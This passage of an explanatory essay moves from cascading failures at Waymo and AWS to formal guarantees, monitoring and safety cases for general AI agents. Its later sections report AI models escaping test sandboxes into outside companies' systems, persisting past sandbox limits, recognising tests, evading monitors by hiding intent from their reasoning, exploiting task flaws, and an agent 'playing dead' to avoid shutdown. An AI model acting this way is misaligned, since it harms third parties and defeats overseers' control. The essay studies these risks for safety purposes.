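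Waymo's own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), indicates that dark traffic lights were within the taxis' operating domain. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that Saturday. However, a car may request confirmation that it is making the safest choice. The power cut caused a surge of these requests, a backlog formed, and some cars waited so long for a response that they added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

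An invented example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose 300 taxis each request confirmation once in 30 minutes of driving. That makes ten requests a minute, so staff who can answer 20 a minute seem ample. When a power cut turns off the traffic lights, each taxi requests confirmation after every five minutes of driving. The staff can still release only 20 taxis a minute, so on average 100 are moving and 200 are standing still, each for ten minutes. Doubling the staff would still leave 100 standing. If the taxis' software were confident enough to request confirmation only once in 20 minutes of driving, 15 requests a minute would arrive and the queue would disappear. Waymo is taking this approach by giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively.

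The staffing in the example was enough as long as the taxis needed help at different times. A test with one car at one dark signal would not reveal the problem, because the staff would respond to the car immediately.

Each waiting taxi satisfied passive safety, since a stationary car cannot drive into anyone. But passive safety applies to each car separately and does not require it to leave room for an ambulance. A stopped taxi is also part of the next taxi's environment. A commentary by Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to move particular cars first. This is difficult if the remote assistance system treats each car as independent.

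Waymo's account is the best available explanation, but it comes from the company whose cars were stuck, and it does not state how many cars waited or for how long. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also disabled cellular networks. Waymo blames the backlog for the delays and does not mention lost connections, so it is unclear how much each contributed. This matters for the remedy, because more staff cannot help a car without a connection. Waymo also attributes the gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage and the number of disabled traffic lights.

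### The Amazon Web Services outage

A backlog can outlast its cause by many hours. On the night of 19 October 2025, customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing capacity, lost access to the DynamoDB database in its Northern Virginia region. Many other AWS services depend on this database. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the loss to the programs that maintain the database's internet addresses.

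One AWS program regularly writes a new plan listing the current addresses, and three copies of another program apply these plans independently. Before applying a plan, each copy checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. On the night of the failure, one copy was unusually slow. While it was working through an old plan, another copy applied a much newer one and began deleting outdated plans. The slow copy then overwrote the new addresses with its old ones, and the clean-up deleted the old plan along with all the addresses in it. The slow copy's check was correct when it was made but out of date by the time the copy acted on it. AWS runs three copies for resilience, and the failure came from an interaction between two of them.

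| Time (Pacific) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 PM | The database's address record becomes empty |
| 2:25 AM | Engineers finish restoring the addresses |
| 4:14 AM | Engineers limit incoming work and start to restart the programs that manage the servers |
| 5:28 AM | These programs are again in control of all servers |
| 10:36 AM | New virtual machines again receive their network settings without delay |
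| 1:50 PM | The virtual machine service is back to normal |

The original fault lasted 2 hours and 37 minutes, and the virtual machine service needed another 11 hours and 25 minutes to recover. Virtual machines already running stayed healthy, but customers had trouble starting new ones. AWS's management programs hold a lease on each physical server and need the database to confirm it every few minutes. Many leases ran out during the fault. When the database returned, the programs tried to renew them, but there were so many that attempts timed out, and each failed attempt added work to the queue. AWS calls this state "congestive collapse" and says it had no established procedure for recovering from it.

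Meanwhile, an automatic fallback removed working capacity. AWS's load balancers, which distribute traffic among machines, take a machine out of service when it fails a health check. New machines were entering service before their network settings had arrived, so healthy machines went in and out of service as they failed one check and passed the next. The alternating results overloaded the health-check system, which then triggered a switch away from whole groups of machines. Engineers restored the capacity by turning off this automatic switch. The fallback relied on the assumption that a failed check means a faulty machine, which was often false that morning.

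### Metastable failure

*Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) describes failures in which a system stays in a bad state after the trigger has gone. AWS does not use the term "metastable failure", but the collapse of its lease system fits the description, because the programs still could not catch up without help after the database had recovered.

Repeated requests are the best-known cause. Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, model a server that can answer 35 requests per time step. Clients send 30 new requests per step, and repeat any request after every four steps without an answer. The server works through originals and repeats in order of arrival. Now let a burst of extra requests arrive in step 0, after which the load returns to 30:

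| Step | Queue after 100 extra requests | Queue after 200 extra requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 195 |
| 3 | 80 | 180 |
| 4 | 75 | 265 |
| 8 | 55 | 365 |
| 12 | 35 | 465 |

After the smaller burst, the server answers every request before the client would resend it. With spare capacity for five requests per step, it empties the queue by step 19. After the larger burst, 90 requests are still unanswered when step 4 begins, so the clients resend them. From then on, new requests also wait more than four steps, and clients send each of them at least twice. The server receives at least 60 requests per step instead of 30, and the queue keeps growing. In steps 10 and 11, the server only answers repeats of requests it has already answered.

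Emptying the queue is not enough to end this. If the operators delete everything in it after step 12, clients are still waiting for answers to 225 requests and send them again, so the queue is back at 205 four steps later. If the operators also turn away new requests during those four steps, the queue reaches only 85 and then drains. AWS's engineers likewise limited incoming work and restarted the management programs, which cleared the queues.

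Farahbakhsh and colleagues explain why such a system can fail although each part works correctly. They give every component a potential function, which is zero in good states and is never increased by the component's own actions, much like a Lyapunov function. The server's potential is the number of waiting requests beyond what it can answer in one step, and it falls to zero if fewer than 35 requests arrive per step. The clients' potential depends on the number of unanswered requests, and it falls if answers arrive faster than new requests. Each side recovers if the other works normally. After a large burst, neither recovers, because the clients' repeated requests overload the server and the server's useless answers leave the clients waiting.

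They prove that a metastable failure requires a cycle of components in which each can raise the next one's potential or keep it from falling. A designer who finds no such cycle can therefore rule out such a failure, as long as the chosen potential functions describe the system correctly. A cycle does not make the failure certain, because the outcome also depends on the order in which the components act. If the server answers original requests before repeats, unanswered originals fall by five per step however many repeats arrive, and the server clears the larger burst in 39 steps. Clients can also wait longer before each successive repeat, but then some get their answers later.

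Oscillation is another symptom. Farahbakhsh and colleagues analysed an incident at a large gaming platform where the number of active servers kept rising and falling. A manager program put servers to sleep when they failed to report in time and woke idle ones to replace them. Because waking a server took longer than putting one to sleep, the remaining servers became overloaded and failed to report too. In their redesign, the manager delays every sleep command by more than the waking time plus the reporting interval. If waking takes five steps and servers report every three, the delay must exceed eight steps. They proved that the redesigned manager recovers after any temporary wave of crashes, but the proof covers a model of the platform, not the production system.

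The pattern is common in large computing services. *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, by Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, found 22 cases of it at 11 organisations in public incident reports, and attributed to it at least four of 15 major AWS outages within a decade. Public reports over-represent large and well-documented failures, so these numbers do not give a failure rate. The engineer Marc Brooker (2021) welcomed the work of Bronson and colleagues but thought it overstated its novelty, because control engineers and operations researchers had long known about such problems.

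Researchers are less sure that anyone can predict these failures in a real system. Bronson and colleagues say the failures are much easier to explain afterwards than to predict. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing models, simulators and emulated services to predict when a service becomes vulnerable, and demonstrates the method on a simple example. Farahbakhsh and colleagues call their method a modest first step because production systems contain far more interactions than their models.

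After the October outage, AWS announced a limit on how much capacity a load balancer can remove after failed health checks, and throttling of incoming work based on queue length. It is also adding tests of the lease system's recovery to its existing scale tests. Such tests have to load the system heavily enough to expose a failure to recover. In the retry example, a test with 100 extra requests would end with an empty queue and would not show what happens at 200.

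## Whether the guarantees can extend to general-purpose AI agents

Waymo and AWS overlooked particular interactions even in systems whose parts their own engineers had designed. A general-purpose AI agent works in surroundings that nobody designed as a whole. It is a language model connected to software tools, such as a web browser, an email account and a terminal for running programs, and it chooses which tool to use next. For example, the company that owns the delivery robots might use an agent to run its office, where it answers customers, pays bills and repairs the booking software.

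The robot's closed loop had nine pairs of mode and pavement, but the agent's next action depends on all the text it has received. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (word fragments), there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 tokens. The agent's environment also includes customers, banks and every website it can reach. Researchers disagree about whether this complexity rules out a useful proof or only makes one hard to produce.

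### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers can give even general AI systems a quantitative guarantee if they build three components. A safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. A world model predicts the effects of the AI's actions. A verifier checks that the AI, or a particular output, satisfies the specification in that model, and produces a certificate that others can audit. The AI may remain a black box, like the main controller in the Simplex architecture.

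Dalrymple and colleagues consider testing insufficient on its own. OpenAI and others evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways round its safety precautions within a day of its release. Test results also apply only if the system operates in conditions similar to the tests, and a capable AI might recognise a test and behave differently. Powerful AI will create new situations, so they think developers should assume that distribution shift will occur.

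They grade world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. The examples in the last column apply the scale to the office agent.

| Level | World model | Example for the office agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data | Past emails serve as training data |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network predicts customers' replies |
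| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, which developers test against models made by people | A learned model of why customers complain, which developers compare with published research |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | The same model after experts have checked all of it |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they correctly simplify the laws of physics | A model of the office server's hardware |
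| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | No outgoing email contains a stored password |

Verifiers are rated on a scale from 0 to 10. Levels 1 to 5 are tests and increasingly automated searches for failures. At levels 6 and 7 the search would cover every possible input if it ran for ever, and at level 8 its operators also know how much remains uncovered after a finite time. Level 9 gives a sound upper limit on the probability of failure, and level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read. Dalrymple and colleagues count only levels 8 to 10 as strong guarantees. The Lyapunov proof for the robot in drive mode would reach level 10, because a reader can check it in two lines.

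### Whether anyone can build the world model

Critics object that we lack faithful models of people and open environments, so a proof would cover little of what matters. Dalrymple and colleagues partly agree. They doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both highly accurate and understandable, and note that such a model would itself be a general AI. They suggest listing everything a person might do, without predicting what the person will do, and having the verifier check every case.

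This works for the robot because pedestrians have a top speed and the robot can stop. But a customer who receives an email from an agent can respond in countless ways. If the specification requires that nobody comes to harm and the model lets the customer do anything, some response to every email leads to harm, so the verifier must reject every email. Limiting the model to a shorter list of responses makes the agent useful again, but the proof then holds only if customers never do anything the designer left out.

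"Harm" is also hard to define. If a designer measures it by the number of complaints, the agent could satisfy the specification by making it difficult to complain. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that such substitute measures can fail once an AI optimises for them, a problem known as Goodhart's law.

Their reply to the objection about complexity is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε per step. A policy that provably satisfies the specification in the model for n steps then satisfies it in reality with a probability of at least

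(1 − ε)ⁿ.

For an agent that takes 10,000 steps, an error probability of at most ε = 0.0001 per step guarantees only a 37 percent chance of finishing without an error. To guarantee a 99.9 percent chance, ε must be about one in ten million. Confirming that figure with 95 percent confidence from observation alone would take about 30 million error-free steps under conditions that match later use.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans, and that if the world is predictable enough for that, it must be possible to build sufficiently accurate models. However, an AI needs to find only one way to cause harm, while a guarantee has to cover every way that harm could happen. The AI's predictions may also be inside a neural network that nobody can audit.

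They add that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes those assumptions explicit. This is a good reason to write them down, but it doesn't show that people can write down enough of them for a useful proof.

The critics' case is weakest where the specification concerns software alone. If an AI translates a program into another language, the specification can require both programs to do the same thing, and the world model only has to describe the permitted inputs. Dalrymple and colleagues expect early successes from such tasks, and from devices such as DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

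### ARIA's change of direction

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on these ideas since 2024 through a programme that Dalrymple originally led. ARIA initially planned to demonstrate frontier AI under mathematical guarantees in safety-critical industries. It hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies the AI's actions.

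Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, says the plan changed because AI had advanced faster than expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA moved £18 million from fine-tuning AI models to tools for writing and checking formal proofs. The programme now aims for AI agents to produce software, chip designs and control systems, together with evidence that these are correct.

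The initial focus of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme is cybersecurity. According to an interview published by ARIA (2025), results in information technology come back quickly, and DARPA, the US defence research agency, showed a decade ago that formal verification can make software meaningfully secure. The programme's funding page invited new proposals in autumn 2026, and the programme is due to end in late 2027.

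ARIA's new plan puts less weight on guaranteeing what an agent does and more on guaranteeing what it makes. A proof that booking software never charges a customer twice does not cover the agent that wrote the software, which may still email that customer's address to a stranger. ARIA made this change for reasons of speed and politics, so it is not evidence that a gatekeeper is technically impossible. Ammann also expects that, as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to check. The critics' doubts are about those specifications and assumptions.

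### A stability theorem for shutdown

If an agent is safe in one setting, a proof might show that it remains safe in similar ones. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) prove two results of this kind in *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*. They call an agent safe if it eventually enters a set of states it cannot leave, such as shutdown. They chose shutdown because a power-seeking agent would avoid it in almost any scenario.

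One result concerns agents that are nearly optimal for a known reward function in a Markov decision process. Suppose that every policy within ε of the optimum reaches shutdown within N steps on average, from any starting state. Then there is a positive δ such that, in any process less than δ away from the original, every policy within ε/2 of the optimum reaches shutdown within N + 1 steps on average, provided no other state in the new process resembles shutdown too closely.

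Two states are close if each action earns similar rewards in both and leads to states that are themselves close:

d(s, t) = max over actions a of [c·|R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + (1 − c)·W(P(s, a), P(t, a))].

Here R is the reward, P gives the probabilities of the next states, and c sets the weight of immediate rewards. W is the minimum total movement needed to turn one set of probabilities into the other, where each movement is measured as the amount of probability moved times the distance between the two states. Gunter and colleagues compare two processes by matching each state with its closest counterpart in the other process and taking the largest distance between matched states.

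The condition about resemblance is essential. Suppose that a stop command ends the office agent's program for good on the old server but only puts it on standby on the new one, where it has a 0.001 probability of returning to work at each step. With rewards between 0 and 1 and c = 0.1, standby is less than 0.01 away from true shutdown, so the two servers count as almost identical. Yet on the new server the agent resumes work after 1,000 steps on average.

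Gunter and colleagues call this "playing dead". The theorem requires every other state in the new process to be more than √δ away from shutdown. If δ were 0.01, the distance would have to exceed 0.1, and the new server would not meet the condition. The theorem needs this condition because, as they prove, without it an arbitrarily small change can create a process in which no nearly optimal agent ever shuts down.

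The theorem proves that δ exists, but δ may be extremely small. Checking the distance also requires a lot of computation. For two processes with 1,000 states each and ten actions, the worst case takes on the order of 10¹⁷ operations, or several years at a billion per second. Developers must also know what reward the agent pursues, which may differ from the one they used in training. The definition of safety is also weak. If a random fault switches the agent off with a probability of one in 1,000 per step, the agent counts as safe with N = 1,000, whatever it does in the meantime.

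The other result covers language models and needs no reward function. A state consists of the model's embedding of its input, which is a list of numbers inside the network, together with facts about the world that the model cannot see. Each token it produces is an action. The model must stay fixed, and its output probabilities may change only at a limited rate b as the embedding moves. With n states, the size of a change in the environment is

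D = ½·n·b·(total movement of the embeddings) + (total change in the transition probabilities).

If D is small enough, the probability of eventually reaching shutdown falls by less than

m·k·(1 + k)·D, with k = 1/(1 − λ).

Here m is the number of shutdown states, k is roughly the number of steps the agent takes before it shuts down, and λ is the largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix for the states from which the agent can still reach shutdown.

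For an agent with k = 100, one shutdown state, 1,000 other states and b = 1, D must be below about one millionth to guarantee that the agent's probability of shutdown falls by less than one percentage point. Even if the transition probabilities don't change, each embedding can then move by only about two trillionths of a unit on average. Rewording a single email would probably exceed this limit.

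Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds may be too narrow for practical use, and they expect the problem to worsen as models become more capable. A more capable model is better at distinguishing tests from real use, so its embeddings of the two are further apart. Developers can at least measure that distance and track whether it grows.

### Limits that software enforces during operation

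Developers currently rely on software that restricts and monitors agents while they run. For example, a filter that lets the office agent connect to only three listed servers needs no model of customers. Such a filter resembles a simple form of shielding, but its designers choose the forbidden actions themselves instead of computing which ones lead to danger.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes several layers of such limits. The company trains its frontier models without live internet access. Sandboxes (restricted environments for running programs) limit what a model may do, virtual machines separate its work from the underlying computer, and network barriers cut the whole cluster off from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually try to break out, so that engineers can find weaknesses.

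Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI also uses classifiers to inspect a model's internal activity at every token. The classifiers pass concerns to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If the alert is for a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company estimates that monitoring adds 20 percent to the computation needed to run the monitored models.

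IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the November post, adds that OpenAI can halt research models' output within 35 seconds of a stop command. As in the Simplex architecture, the switch is separate from the controller it guards, and it does not depend on the individual research task to shut itself down.

Stopping an agent is therefore much faster than deciding to stop it. Under the August targets, up to an hour could pass between a concern and a pause, and an agent that acts every ten seconds would take 360 actions in an hour. A pause within an hour may be soon enough if damage builds up over days, but if a single action can publish a customer database, only a filter that blocks the action beforehand helps.

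The speed and cost figures are the company's own, and they do not include the share of violations the monitor misses. A Simplex proof needs a verified monitor, but these classifiers are learned. OpenAI also says that effective monitoring depends on how reliably a model's reasoning and actions reveal unsafe behaviour. A model is harder to catch if it leaves its intention to cheat out of its written reasoning.

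### Test environments that were not isolated

Developers test dangerous capabilities on the assumption that the tests cannot affect outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI later concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and that its largest planned run remained on hold.

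Anthropic was also affected. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* reports that in July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three companies while it was testing the models' hacking skills. It disclosed a fourth case on 9 September. On 20 September, according to IT之家, a configuration error gave an OpenAI model in training limited internet access despite the network isolation. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

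For a sandbox, the agent inside it is the environment, and that environment had changed. In July OpenAI reported that earlier models stopped when they met the limits of a sandbox and returned to the user. A new model, which could work towards a goal for much longer, often kept trying and looked for ways to act outside the sandbox. Earlier models had therefore tested a sandbox much less than its record of containing them suggested.

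Suppose each attempt to escape a sandbox succeeds with a probability of one in 10,000. A model that stops after one attempt will almost never escape, while a model that makes 10,000 independent attempts in the same sandbox has a 63 percent chance of escaping.

More layers reduce the risk, but how much depends on whether they fail independently. If three layers each fail in one percent of runs, and the failures are independent, all three would fail together in one run out of a million. But one configuration error can open several layers at once, and a persistent agent can keep looking for one.

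The disclosures don't include the number of comparable tests that stayed contained, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate. They do show that these particular environments, which were assumed to be isolated, were not. Supporters of formal proofs can argue that verified software would have left fewer weaknesses to find. But a proof about the software doesn't protect against a wrong configuration unless somebody thinks to include the configuration in the proof.

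### Safety cases before training continues

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Unlike a mathematical proof, a safety case can combine theorems with test results and operating procedures, and can include arguments for the assumptions on which a theorem depends.

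On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 had required safeguards during development for models that reached its "Critical" threshold. The new proposal applies regardless of threshold. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power is hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

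The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* sets out what the documentation should cover. Developers should avoid rewarding models for exploiting flaws in their tasks, track whether models recognise when they are being tested, and let models from the current run attack the sandbox so that engineers can fix the weaknesses they find. They should also keep tamper-proof records of agents' activity. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the later use of a model inside or outside the company.

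IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that several senior managers should review each case, and any one of them should be able to veto the run. The run should also pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. These controls are useful, but the reviewers work for the company that wants the run to continue. By November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases.

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports a broader proposal from OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever their models were about to cross a set capability threshold. For the first threshold, the criteria would focus on whether people can still monitor the models, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as capability grows. The proposal leaves open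 who would enforce the requirement. It would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but outsiders cannot verify the perplexity values OpenAI has published.

Independent testers could supply some of the missing evidence. If they planted 300 representative violations and the monitor caught every one, they could claim with 95 percent confidence that it misses fewer than one percent. They would need to repeat the test for each new model, since the July incidents involved behaviour that earlier models had not displayed. A miss rate that stayed low over several generations would support the case for run-time limits, but if it rose with capability, the limits would be losing their value as developers came to depend on them.

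Gunter and colleagues suggest testing whether agents that meet the stability theorem's conditions also withstand changes larger than the proof covers. If they do, the tiny margins may be due more to a conservative proof than to fragile agents.

A field trial of a gatekeeper would address the main dispute more directly. A company could let an agent handle its purchasing for a year, publish the world model and the specification in advance, and state an upper limit on the probability of a violation. Suppliers, prices and software would change during that time. If violations stayed within the limit and the agent still got its work done, critics could no longer claim that open environments rule out useful models. If the gatekeeper blocked most purchases, or if most of the harm came from events missing from the model, the critics would have the better case.
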